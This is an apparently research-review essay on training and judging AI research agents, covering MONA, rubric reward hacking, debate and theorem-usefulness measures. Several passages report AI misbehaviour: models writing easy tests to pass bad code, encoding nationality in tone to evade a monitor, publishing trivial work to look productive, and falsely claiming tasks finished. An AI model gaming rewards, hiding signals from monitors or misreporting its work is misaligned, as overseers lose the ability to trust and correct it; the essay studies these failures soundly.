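Some of the models' errors came from confusing relevance with quality. Baig and colleagues generated each proposal from a question and told the judges not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. The models often focused on that anyway. When both proposals in a comparison addressed the same question, removing the question was followed by a 17-point rise in accuracy, though on only 18 comparisons. A model that makes this error might overrate the theory of sincerity because the theory uses the same vocabulary as the goal.

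The researchers disagreed for several reasons. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In another 23%, they disagreed on empirical questions, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, but an early review is meant to decide which experiments to run. In 21% of cases, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

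Agreement doesn't establish that the researchers are right, because nobody carried out the proposals. If direction A were better but two reviewers each independently chose direction B 70% of the time, they would still agree in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), which is more often than Baig and colleagues' researchers agreed before discussion. Experience isn't proof of accuracy either, since the experts who predicted the results of language research for Wen and colleagues did no better than chance.

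### Approval without later outcomes

Compared with rewards based on results, early approval gives an agent less reason to plan a deception over several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method around this advantage, called MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval").

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its return, which includes later rewards. Under MONA, the agent learns at step t to maximise only

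r_t + approval_t

The approval is the overseer's estimate, made when the action is taken, of how much the action will help later. Training accounts for the action's later effects only through this estimate. If the action leads to a high reward five steps later, the training algorithm does not credit the action with that reward.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which let it pass with bad code. With MONA, it had no reason to make the tests easy, because its reward for writing them didn't depend on whether its code later passed. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

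In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, while a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found none. Under MONA, the model didn't learn to do this.

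The approval must not depend on the action's later effects. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen model that read the summary, the hidden signals returned. The safest kind of overseer approves a step only if they could use it to finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. The agent can then use plans that the overseer can understand but couldn't have produced.

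In the detector project, an agent trained on final results might choose a test in the first month that a detector can pass by measuring only the length of statements, then submit such a detector in the sixth month. With a MONA step of one month, the agent's first-month choice wouldn't be rewarded for the later success. The agent would use the easy test only if the reviewer approved of it at the time. The laboratory could also assign each reward after one month instead of six.

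The drawback is that the agent can't learn from successes that the overseer failed to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo to play it, because the overseer would have disapproved and the eventual win would not have counted towards the move's reward.

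Go has an exact final score, so learning from unexpected wins is safe. In research, an unexpected success may be a discovery or a flaw in the test, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing some discoveries in return for protection against flawed tests. In early 2025 they recommended their method for much more capable future systems, not for those of the time. The method doesn't protect against reward hacking within a single step, such as writing a report that flatters the reviewer. Their evidence comes from two-step tasks and a simple grid game, which are much shorter than a six-month project.

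### An early review of A and B

Suppose the laboratory rewards its agent with a review at the end of the first month, and the reviewer prefers B, the theory of sincerity, to A, the broken detectors, 70% of the time. The laboratory uses the reward that Tong and colleagues used for ideas, in which each report earns the share of comparisons it wins. Take a group of eight reports, four from each direction, and assume that two reports from the same direction are equally likely to win. The average rewards are

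A: (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3) / 7 ≈ 0.39
B: (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7) / 7 ≈ 0.61

The group's average reward is 0.5, so on average A's reports get a negative advantage and B's a positive one. Unlike a reward for final success, the early review provides a training signal from almost every group, but most of these signals favour B. The model's success rate would fall from 3.7% to 1%. The laboratory couldn't detect this drop from the average reward, which is always 0.5 because every comparison has one winner and one loser.

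MONA wouldn't correct the problem, because if the reviewer's approval is the only reward for choosing a direction, the agent never learns from A's eventual successes. Ye and Benton's method could make the review much less work, but the proxy would learn the reviewer's preference for B.

Criteria written for the project could change the result. The laboratory might ask whether the agent has tested a detector, recorded where the detector failed and said what result would make the agent change direction. A's untidy notes might meet all three criteria, while B's theorems might meet none. An agent could still meet them by running one token test and spending the rest of the month on theory, so the criteria would also have to cover how it used its budget. To write them, the laboratory would need to know that early tests matter more than a complete theory, which may not be true for every goal.

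A reviewer doesn't need to be very accurate to teach the agent this one choice. If the reviewer preferred A 55% of the time, A's average reward would be about 0.53 and B's about 0.47. Over enough groups, the agent would learn to choose A every time and would succeed in 10% of projects. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons. A consistent preference for polished theory doesn't, so a judge could choose correctly in 77% of varied comparisons and still train the agent badly if the other 23% have something in common that the agent can learn to produce.

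## Why do judged rewards drift towards plausible but unproductive work?

A judge can give a research idea a high score because the idea is promising or because it has *polish*, meaning anything that impresses the judge without making success more likely, such as confident wording, neat headings or a theorem nobody will use. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, models trained to judge answers tend to rely on length and formatting because those features were correlated with quality in their training data.

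### Choosing the best of 100 ideas

Suppose the laboratory asks its agent for 100 research ideas and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Each score is the sum of the idea's promise and its polish, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 normally distributed values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning idea scores about 3.5 on average, and half of that is promise. A judge that ignored polish would have picked an idea with an average promise of about 2.5 instead of 1.8.

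If σ_p is the standard deviation of promise and σ_q is that of polish, the general formula is

expected promise of the winner ≈ 2.5 × σ_p² / √(σ_p² + σ_q²)

When polish varies three times as much as promise, the winner's expected score rises to 7.9, but only 0.8 of that comes from promise. The winning idea scores more than twice as high as before but is less than half as promising. Asking for 10,000 ideas instead of 100 would raise the expected score to 12.2, but the expected promise to only 1.2.

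Selection still helps a little in this example, since a randomly picked idea has an average promise of 0. Selection does harm if the agent gains polish by giving up promise, for instance by spending time on the write-up that it needed for experiments. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two, the winner's expected promise is about 0.5 below average, and choosing from more ideas lowers it further.

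Training repeats this selection many times, because GRPO makes the high-scoring attempts in each group more likely and then samples the next group from the updated model. If polish varies three times as much as promise, on average nine tenths of an attempt's lead over its group comes from polish. Polish is probably also easier to reproduce than promise. The model can learn to open every report with a tidy summary, whereas finding the right layer in one neural network may not help it find the right layer in the next. Once the model stops getting better at finding promising ideas, its score can keep rising as its reports become more polished.

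### Scores that rise while quality falls

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern with rubric rewards. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions, with a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, checking each answer against written criteria and supplying the reward. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both sets of scores rose at first, but the scores Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while those from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the scores Sonnet gave fell about 22 points from their peak.

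By then, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question ran to the length limit. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge couldn't make one score rise while the other fell. The stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the empty templates suggest that the decline was real. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced reward hacking by building known biases into a judge. This is further evidence that the judge's biases are enough to cause it.

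A stronger training judge reduces the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger training judge, using a panel of three leading models as a reference. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

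But even training with the strong judge didn't make the answers better overall. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it graded without one. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics' content is the cause. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

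A rubric for the first month of the detector project could easily have the same fault. The laboratory can list what a good report should contain, such as definitions, a plan and a survey of earlier work, but listing all the ways a theory can turn out not to matter is much harder.

### Do errors collect where reviewers miss them?

In May 2026, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute applied similar reasoning to research itself in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the work of making future AI systems safe. They assume that the agents are not *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing goals of their own. They say this work includes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging which directions are worth pursuing.

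Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback makes research look correct to human reviewers. Reviewers make systematic mistakes on these tasks, so research can look correct without being correct. Training discourages the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss. The researchers also argue that continued training could make these errors harder and harder to spot.

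This drift can happen without any intent to deceive. In a hypothetical example, an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training eliminates every error that reviewers catch, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. If reviewers still catch each kind at the same rate, they will find only 9 of these 50 errors, or 18%, compared with half at the start.

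The agent in this example makes half as many errors as before, so concentrating errors in blind spots doesn't necessarily increase their number. The number increases only if work with an unnoticed error wins approval more easily than sound work. This is plausible for research directions, because a valid theorem that leads nowhere is usually easier to produce than a direction that works, and a reviewer who can't tell them apart rewards both equally.

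The argument also depends on reviewers sharing the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. So a whole field can be wrong in the same way, but there is less evidence about whether today's reviewers share mistakes. The low agreement that Baig and colleagues measured among AI safety researchers could come from random errors, which largely cancel out in training.

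The results from Mahmoud and colleagues support the claim that training exploits a judge's blind spots, at least when the judge is weak. They give less support to the idea that errors get subtler, because training mostly produced more of the same mistakes in nearly the same mix. In about a third of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a criterion that required several. In another fifth, the judge gave credit to an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. However, these judges were models grading answers to questions, and people reviewing months of research may fail differently.

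Bowkis and colleagues also think that these errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research, because training optimises AI research more strongly for approval. But they offer no direct comparison, and human scientists also write to persuade reviewers. They acknowledge that science has usually recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed it, but they worry about AI safety in particular, where a mistaken judgement could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The detector project is less exposed to this risk because the final test would reveal a useless theory after six months.

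### Research agents that look productive

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes this drift in research agents. Its system, Station, gives six agents a research question but no score. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers in an internal archive after another model has reviewed them. Every 50 rounds, each agent must assess its own work as if it were an outside expert. One prompt for this assessment warns that Station agents have often engaged in reward hacking to appear productive, such as by publishing trivial or flawed papers and writing endless diagnostic tools and analyses on minor problems.

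Du and Chung don't report how often either happened. They used existing models without further training, so Station's review process can't have trained the agents to behave this way. The habits may come from earlier training, or the agents may have chosen easier questions, which Du and Chung call the *streetlight effect*, after the habit of searching where the light is best. For example, when asked how a neural network represents time, the agents often worked on improving the network's memory instead, which gave them a clear number to track.

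A researcher who had published a paper on one of the research questions rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The researcher scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and commented that they focused too much on minor details. This is one person's opinion, and it excludes the proposals that matched the published work.

Station has two safeguards against drifting to easier questions: the periodic self-assessment and a supervising agent that holds the others to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. When Du and Chung removed both, the agents rediscovered 57.9% of one paper's findings, down from 75.8%, averaged over three runs. The 60-round commitment could keep an agent working on direction A after its first three detectors failed. But it could just as easily keep one working on theory B, because the supervisor is not allowed to suggest new directions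 and rejects almost all early requests to change.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes his experience working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often left to run for a long time on difficult tasks. On conceptual and writing tasks that no program could check, the models barely seemed to try. On large projects, they often skipped the trickier parts and then claimed to have finished, with long lists of what they had done and sometimes check marks. Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded the appearance of success, and he doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging the work.

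He also asked separate copies of the models to review the work. They caught some problems, but misleading write-ups often persuaded them. Their ratings could be poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. If this pattern is common, polish and promise are negatively correlated, which is when selection does harm in the calculation.

Greenblatt notes that his tasks are unusual and make these problems more common, and developers have since released newer models. He gave about a 70% chance that these particular behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Choosing an early research direction is such a task.

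### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring some of the criteria at each training step. The reward becomes

reward = Σ m_k w_k s_k / Σ m_k w_k

where s_k is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion k and 0 otherwise, w_k is the criterion's weight, and m_k is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. All attempts at the same question face the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing. An answer that is better in many ways tends to keep its lead whichever criteria remain.

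The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak (%) | Medical: late (%) | Science: peak (%) | Science: late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The peaks are also nearly the same, so a laboratory that knew when to stop training would gain little from this method. Each figure comes from a single training run.

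Dropping criteria at random would do little to correct the reviewer's preference for direction B. If B's report satisfies seven of ten equally weighted criteria and A's satisfies three, then on a random five criteria B's will satisfy 3.5 on average and A's 1.5. This adds noise to B's lead but doesn't remove it. The method works against tricks aimed at a single criterion, but a preference for polished theory may affect most of the criteria.

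Near-duplicate criteria cause a similar problem. A rubric might ask for precise definitions, a rigorous framework and clear formal statements, and one style of writing would satisfy all three. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

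Concentrating the reward on fewer criteria seems to make the problem worse. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the reward to the criteria the current model can learn most from. When Yang and colleagues tested this method on the medical questions, the late score was 27.0%, lower than with no remedy. They suspect that the method puts the most pressure on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

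A laboratory could also improve the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins, and presents this as a complement to dropping criteria. *Chasing the Tail* blames over-optimisation on judges that can't reliably tell excellent answers from merely great ones. It derives criteria by comparing varied, very good answers, and reports that this substantially reduces over-optimisation. To do the same for early research, a laboratory would need examples of first-month reports that it knew were excellent because the research was promising, rather than because the reports were polished.

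### Judges that improve with the agent

*The Verification Horizon* concludes from work on coding agents that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents become more capable, and that the checks must therefore develop with the agent. When an agent finds a trick that earns reward without doing the job, it exposes a requirement the developers hadn't written down. They can then add the requirement and continue training.

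In the calculation with 100 ideas, improving the judge so that the spread of polish fell from 3 to 1 would raise the winner's expected promise from 0.8 to 1.8. If the agent then found new kinds of polish that varied as much as the old ones, the expected promise would fall back to 0.8. The laboratory would have to keep improving the judge to keep the gain.

To improve the judge, the laboratory needs outside evidence that the judge is wrong. For coding agents, tests they have never seen can provide it. In the detector project, fresh expert reviews like Ye and Benton's wouldn't, because the reviewers themselves prefer B.

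Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. They show the trained model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or began to widen partway through training. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score did not indicate this peak. The method can't detect a requirement that the rubric leaves out.

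### Making models argue

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and the winner receives the reward. Each model can point out the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge only needs to check that step. An agent defending the theory of sincerity might claim that the theory will soon produce a detector. Its opponent could reply that none of the four theorems refers to anything measurable in a real network, which a reviewer could confirm in minutes.

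Greenblatt's experience suggests why this might help. His reviewers were more likely to catch cheating when he told them what kind to look for, whereas a debater is rewarded for finding any flaw.

A long argument can contain a flaw that neither side can locate, a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Suppose an argument for B has 200 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that every step is right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The opponent can correctly say that the argument probably fails, but whichever step it picks will almost certainly be sound. A judge who checks only that step will side with B.

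One reply is to let the opponent attack the argument without having to find the flaw. In *prover–estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, one model breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. The first model must then challenge those probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, provided the argument is *stable*, which roughly means that small changes to the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The 200-step argument isn't stable, because raising each step's chance of being right from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that the whole argument holds from 13% to 82%. The proof covers only stable arguments, so a debater would have to find one for its research direction.

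Bowkis and colleagues also note that the steps may not be independent. If all 200 steps rest on one assumption that has a 99% chance of being true, and are otherwise sound, the whole argument also has a 99% chance of holding, compared with 13% if the steps were independent. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine uncertain claims that depend on one another. The evidence for a research direction usually consists of such claims, since several experiments may share a method or an assumption.

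Breaking up the question may also leave parts that are hard to judge. For example, the case for B might depend partly on how relevant a theorem about idealised networks is to real ones, and experts could disagree about that as much as about B itself. Bowkis and colleagues think debate is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in AI safety research.

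Debate would probably be most useful against reports that hide something checkable, such as a skipped experiment or a theorem that assumes its conclusion. It would be less useful for comparing two honest reports. In the first month, neither debater knows whether B's theorems will help anyone build a detector, so they can only offer reasons, and a judge who likes elegant theories may find the reasons for B more convincing. The laboratory will learn more once someone tries to build a detector and either uses the theorems or manages without them.

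## Can an idea be rewarded for its later usefulness?

If nobody can tell in the first month whether direction B's theorems will help build a detector, the laboratory could wait and reward each theorem when a working detector uses it. Mathematics is a good place to study this kind of reward because a proof assistant can verify that a theorem is correct, which leaves only its usefulness in doubt. Proof assistants also have libraries that record which earlier results each proof relies on, so anyone can count the uses. Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, contains hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), agents now generate conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, so choosing among them has become the bottleneck.

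### When does a lemma pay for itself?

A useful lemma shortens other proofs. Suppose many proofs need some version of the same 12-line argument. An agent states and proves a general version as a lemma, which takes 30 lines. Later proofs can then cite the lemma in one line, so each of them saves 11 lines. The total effect on the library is

net saving = 11 × number of uses − 30

After two uses, the library is still 8 lines longer than it would have been without the lemma, and after the third it is 3 lines shorter. When the agent writes the lemma, it can measure the lemma's length and estimate how many lines each use will save, but the number of uses depends on proofs that nobody has written yet.

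A few lemmas may also account for most of the uses. Suppose one lemma in ten is used 50 times and the other nine are never used. Together the ten lemmas take 300 lines to write and save 550, so they are worth writing as a group. A reward equal to the net saving would teach the agent to keep writing such lemmas, but only if the laboratory waited for the 50 uses.

*Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) turns this idea into a training objective. It proposes that a good body of theorems is short but lets a mathematician reach many provable statements in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if it brings more statements within reach without adding much length. The agent therefore gains nothing by joining a hundred theorems with "and", because the result is about as long as the hundred separate theorems. It also gains nothing from a clumsy variant of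 a known theorem, because the variant brings nothing new within reach.

Nobody can list all provable statements, let alone find the shortest proof of each. Bengio and Whitammer concede that their objective takes too much computation and suggest looking at how, and how often, other proofs use a theorem, but they didn't test this. Counting uses also leaves out how much each use shortens a proof. Calculating the 11 lines in the example requires the laboratory to know how long each proof would have been without the lemma, but there may be a short proof that nobody has found.

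Bengio and Whitammer also suggest rewarding surprise, which requires no waiting. If a model that has studied the library gives a statement a probability P of being true, a proof of it provides −log₂ P bits of surprise. That is 3 bits if P was 1/8 and almost none if the model was already sure the statement was true. But a surprising theorem can be useless. For example, a model can only guess whether some very distant digit of π is even, and knowing the answer would help with almost no other proof.

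### Measuring compression immediately

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression Is All You Need* that the mathematics people value differs from the many other valid deductions because layers of definitions can compress it. For example, writing 999 as a row of ones takes 999 symbols, but defining symbols for ten and a hundred reduces this to 27, with nine each for the hundreds, tens and ones.

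They measured this effect in Mathlib by replacing every name with its definition until only primitive terms were left. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer of definitions, but the typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens, even for items with 300 layers beneath them. The longest item expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms.

Aksenov and colleagues propose two measures of how interesting an item is:

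reductive compression = fully expanded length / length as written

deductive compression = length of the proof / length of the statement

Reductive compression is high where definitions save a lot of writing, and deductive compression is high where a short statement needs a long proof. Anyone can calculate both as soon as the proof exists, but an agent could easily exploit either.

Because the expanded length doubles with each layer, reductive compression mostly reflects how many layers lie beneath an item. Mathlib's theorem that zero is infinitesimal is a trivial special case, but its ratio is over 10³⁰ because it takes 8 tokens to write and expands to 3.6 × 10³¹ terms. An agent could produce such ratios by making each new definition refer twice to the one before. The hundredth definition would expand to about 10³⁰ terms, though the agent would have proved nothing. Aksenov and colleagues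 warn that this measure could bias an agent towards abstraction. In the detector project, the measure would reward the theory of sincerity for adding layers of terminology.

Deductive compression has a different loophole. One example is the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. A few characters can name an enormous k, but the mathematician Pavel Pudlák showed that, in a sufficiently rich and consistent system, the theorem's shortest proof grows in length at least as fast as √k. If k is a trillion, that is on the order of a million symbols. The agent can therefore get as high a score as it likes by increasing k, though few mathematicians would care about the results.

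To correct for this, Aksenov and colleagues suggest borrowing PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. In their version, an imaginary reader starts at a theorem and repeatedly moves from the current result to one it relies on. Sometimes the reader instead jumps to another item in the library, chosen with a probability proportional to its compression. An item's score is the share of time the reader spends on it, so an item scores well if other high-scoring items depend on it. They haven't tested this method, and they expect the frequency of the jumps to need careful tuning.

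### Theorems that are hard to prove again

In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) select lemmas without waiting for them to be used or relying on compression ratios. Their agent works in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". It starts with three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and "if X then Y". Whenever its search reaches a single formula, that formula is a theorem and the steps so far are its proof, even if the agent was trying to prove something else. The agent trains on these proofs.

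After each round of training, Ota and colleagues choose some of the theorems as lemmas, which the agent can then use in a single step. They first discard any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, "if A then A" makes it unnecessary to keep the same statement with a longer formula in place of A. They then estimate how likely the agent is to prove each remaining theorem again:

reprovability = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

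The theorems with the lowest values become lemmas. A theorem with one success in 18 attempts gets 0.10. One that failed on its only attempt gets 0.33, so a single unlucky failure doesn't make it one of the first chosen.

These criteria correspond to the unknown quantities in the formula for net saving. A general theorem can apply in more places, so it is likely to have more uses. A theorem that the agent struggles to prove again would save more work with each use. Neither criterion guarantees that any later proof will need the theorem.

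Over six rounds, the agent found tens of thousands of theorems and selected 38 as lemmas. The theorems it found included 9 of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved about 7 of the 30 with one attempt at each, but the comparison isn't fair because the agent had searched through many thousands of attempts.

A better test was whether the lemmas helped models that hadn't been used to choose them. GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5 proved more of the problems when Ota and colleagues included the 38 lemmas in the prompt. For example, GPT-5 had failed to prove that A and not-A together imply any statement B, but it succeeded with the help of two lemmas. One was nearly the same statement with its assumptions in the opposite order, and the other was a technical rule whose value isn't obvious. But the models got either all 38 lemmas or none, so the test doesn't show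 that hard-to-reprove theorems help more than others would.

A laboratory should be careful about using reprovability as a reward. As Gangloff points out, how hard a theorem is for a particular prover depends as much on the prover as on the theorem. Ota and colleagues use reprovability only to select lemmas. If the agent were instead rewarded more for theorems it couldn't prove again, it could increase its reward by getting worse at proving them.

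### What do mathematicians single out?

Aksenov and colleagues left open whether their measures agree with human judgement. Gangloff's experiments partly answer this. They cover three ways people single out theorems in Mathlib. Contributors list the main results at the top of each file, curators maintain lists such as "100 theorems", and some theorems, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, appear by name in the documentation.

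The table shows how well different measures identify the theorems that people singled out. Each figure is the chance that a measure ranks a singled-out theorem higher than another theorem from the same area of mathematics, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Length of proof / length of statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
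| Layers of earlier results beneath it | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features available once the theorem has a proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model that reads the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All those features plus the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The ratio of proof to statement is essentially deductive compression. Alone, it predicts better than guessing but not very well. Later use predicts worst of all, and adding it to the features available at the start changes the result by at most 0.003. Waiting to see how later proofs use a theorem therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of whether mathematicians will single it out.

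The result is different for definitions. Contributors listed 2,735 of Mathlib's 43,306 definitions as main definitions. Later use identified these with a score of 0.677, compared with 0.609 for the features available at the start and 0.549 for the language model. Gangloff also found that the form of a definition doesn't predict how much it will be used. This makes it harder for a laboratory to judge direction B early, because much of B's first report consists of definitions.

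Mathematicians also value theorems for their own sake. A proof that there are infinitely many twin primes would be famous even if no later proof cited it. Gangloff's measures predict which theorems people will single out, and these may not be the ones that would help an agent reach its goal. The result for theorems therefore doesn't mean that usage is a poor measure of usefulness.

An agent could also learn to imitate the features. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 valued results, such as special cases and weaker versions. Once trivial variants and clues from the surrounding text were removed, the remaining features ranked the real result first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. They did little better than chance on types of variants missing from the training data. A reward based on these features would therefore do little to stop an agent from filling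 the library with variants of one good theorem.

### Choosing what to define or prove next

An agent also has to decide which concepts to develop before it has proved much about them. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces an environment called FERMAT for studying this choice. The agent starts with a few concepts and combines them to make new ones. For example, it can use multiplication to define divisibility, where x divides y if y = x × z for some number z. It can also make conjectures and send them to an automatic prover.

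The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, so a short program scores how interesting each concept is and steers the agent towards those with the highest scores. Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved these programs by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most successful ones. Each program's fitness was the number of items its agent rediscovered from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems in elementary number theory.

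Starting from basic arithmetic, an agent that chose at random rediscovered an average of 4.4 items in a one-minute run. An agent using the best hand-written measure in the comparison, which favours concepts that take few steps to build, found 8.6. With the best evolved programs, the average rose to 22.4 for FunSearch and 24.0 for EvoAbstract, a new method that also saves reusable pieces of successful programs. The gap between FunSearch and EvoAbstract is too small to mean much, since EvoAbstract's results varied widely and FunSearch did better from the other two starting points.

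So a program can learn to recognise concepts that will prove useful, at least in areas humans have already explored. But the reward came from a textbook list, not from later use, and an agent working on an unsolved problem has no such list. The best programs also overrated the concept "equals", which is important at the start but led the agent to produce many redundant or vacuous statements. Prime numbers caused the opposite problem. Much of number theory depends on them, but the agent discovered them after accumulating so many other concepts that it rarely found anything valuable to do with them.

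*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) describes an agent that uses the history of mathematics as a guide. The agent starts from one paper, follows its citations backwards and forwards, and records how each theorem changed the setting, assumptions or conclusion of an earlier one. It then looks for a next step in the pattern.

In one test, the agents started from a paper on Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take tokens from two piles. The paper proved that relabelling finitely many positions as winning or losing eventually just shifts the original pattern of losing positions by a whole number. An ordinary agent tried to extend this to a family of related games, found that whole-number shifts didn't fit, and returned to the original game. The agent that tracked changes between theorems hit the same problem but kept searching. It found an older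 theorem with fractional shifts and proposed a conjecture that covers both results.

Three language models compared the two agents' conjectures for 30 papers. In 50 of 90 judgements they preferred the conjecture from the agent that tracked changes, in 29 they preferred the ordinary agent's, and in the other 11 they had no consistent preference. The agent that tracked changes therefore won 63% of the judgements with a preference, but these were not independent, because the models were often judging the same pairs. When Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each paper only once, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers preferred that agent's conjecture for 8 of them, without knowing which agent had produced each one. Chance would produce a result at least that good about 19% of the time.

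The language models judged the new method's conjectures to be more significant and ambitious but less plausible. Nobody has proved any of them or used one to prove something else. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that future systems could learn from proof attempts and expert preferences. They warn that rewarding only provability may produce routine consequences of known theorems, while rewarding only ambition may produce claims that are probably false.

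### Plumbing and self-citation

A simple count of uses tends to favour routine technical facts over deep results. Far more proofs rely on the fact that a + b = b + a than on Fermat's Last Theorem. Aksenov and colleagues note that a reader who only follows references ends up at the most basic items in the library. But the scores for later use in Gangloff's table are all above 0.5, which means that the theorems people single out still tend to get more use than others.

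Counting the lines an idea saves, instead of its uses, would help. Suppose a convenience lemma saves one line in each of 1,000 proofs, and a deep theorem saves 400 lines in each of two proofs. The lemma has 500 times as many uses but saves only 1.25 times as many lines (1,000 against 800). Counting lines still doesn't account for what the proofs are for. If the deep theorem's two proofs settle the question the agent was asked and the other 1,000 don't, the agent should work on the deep theorem.

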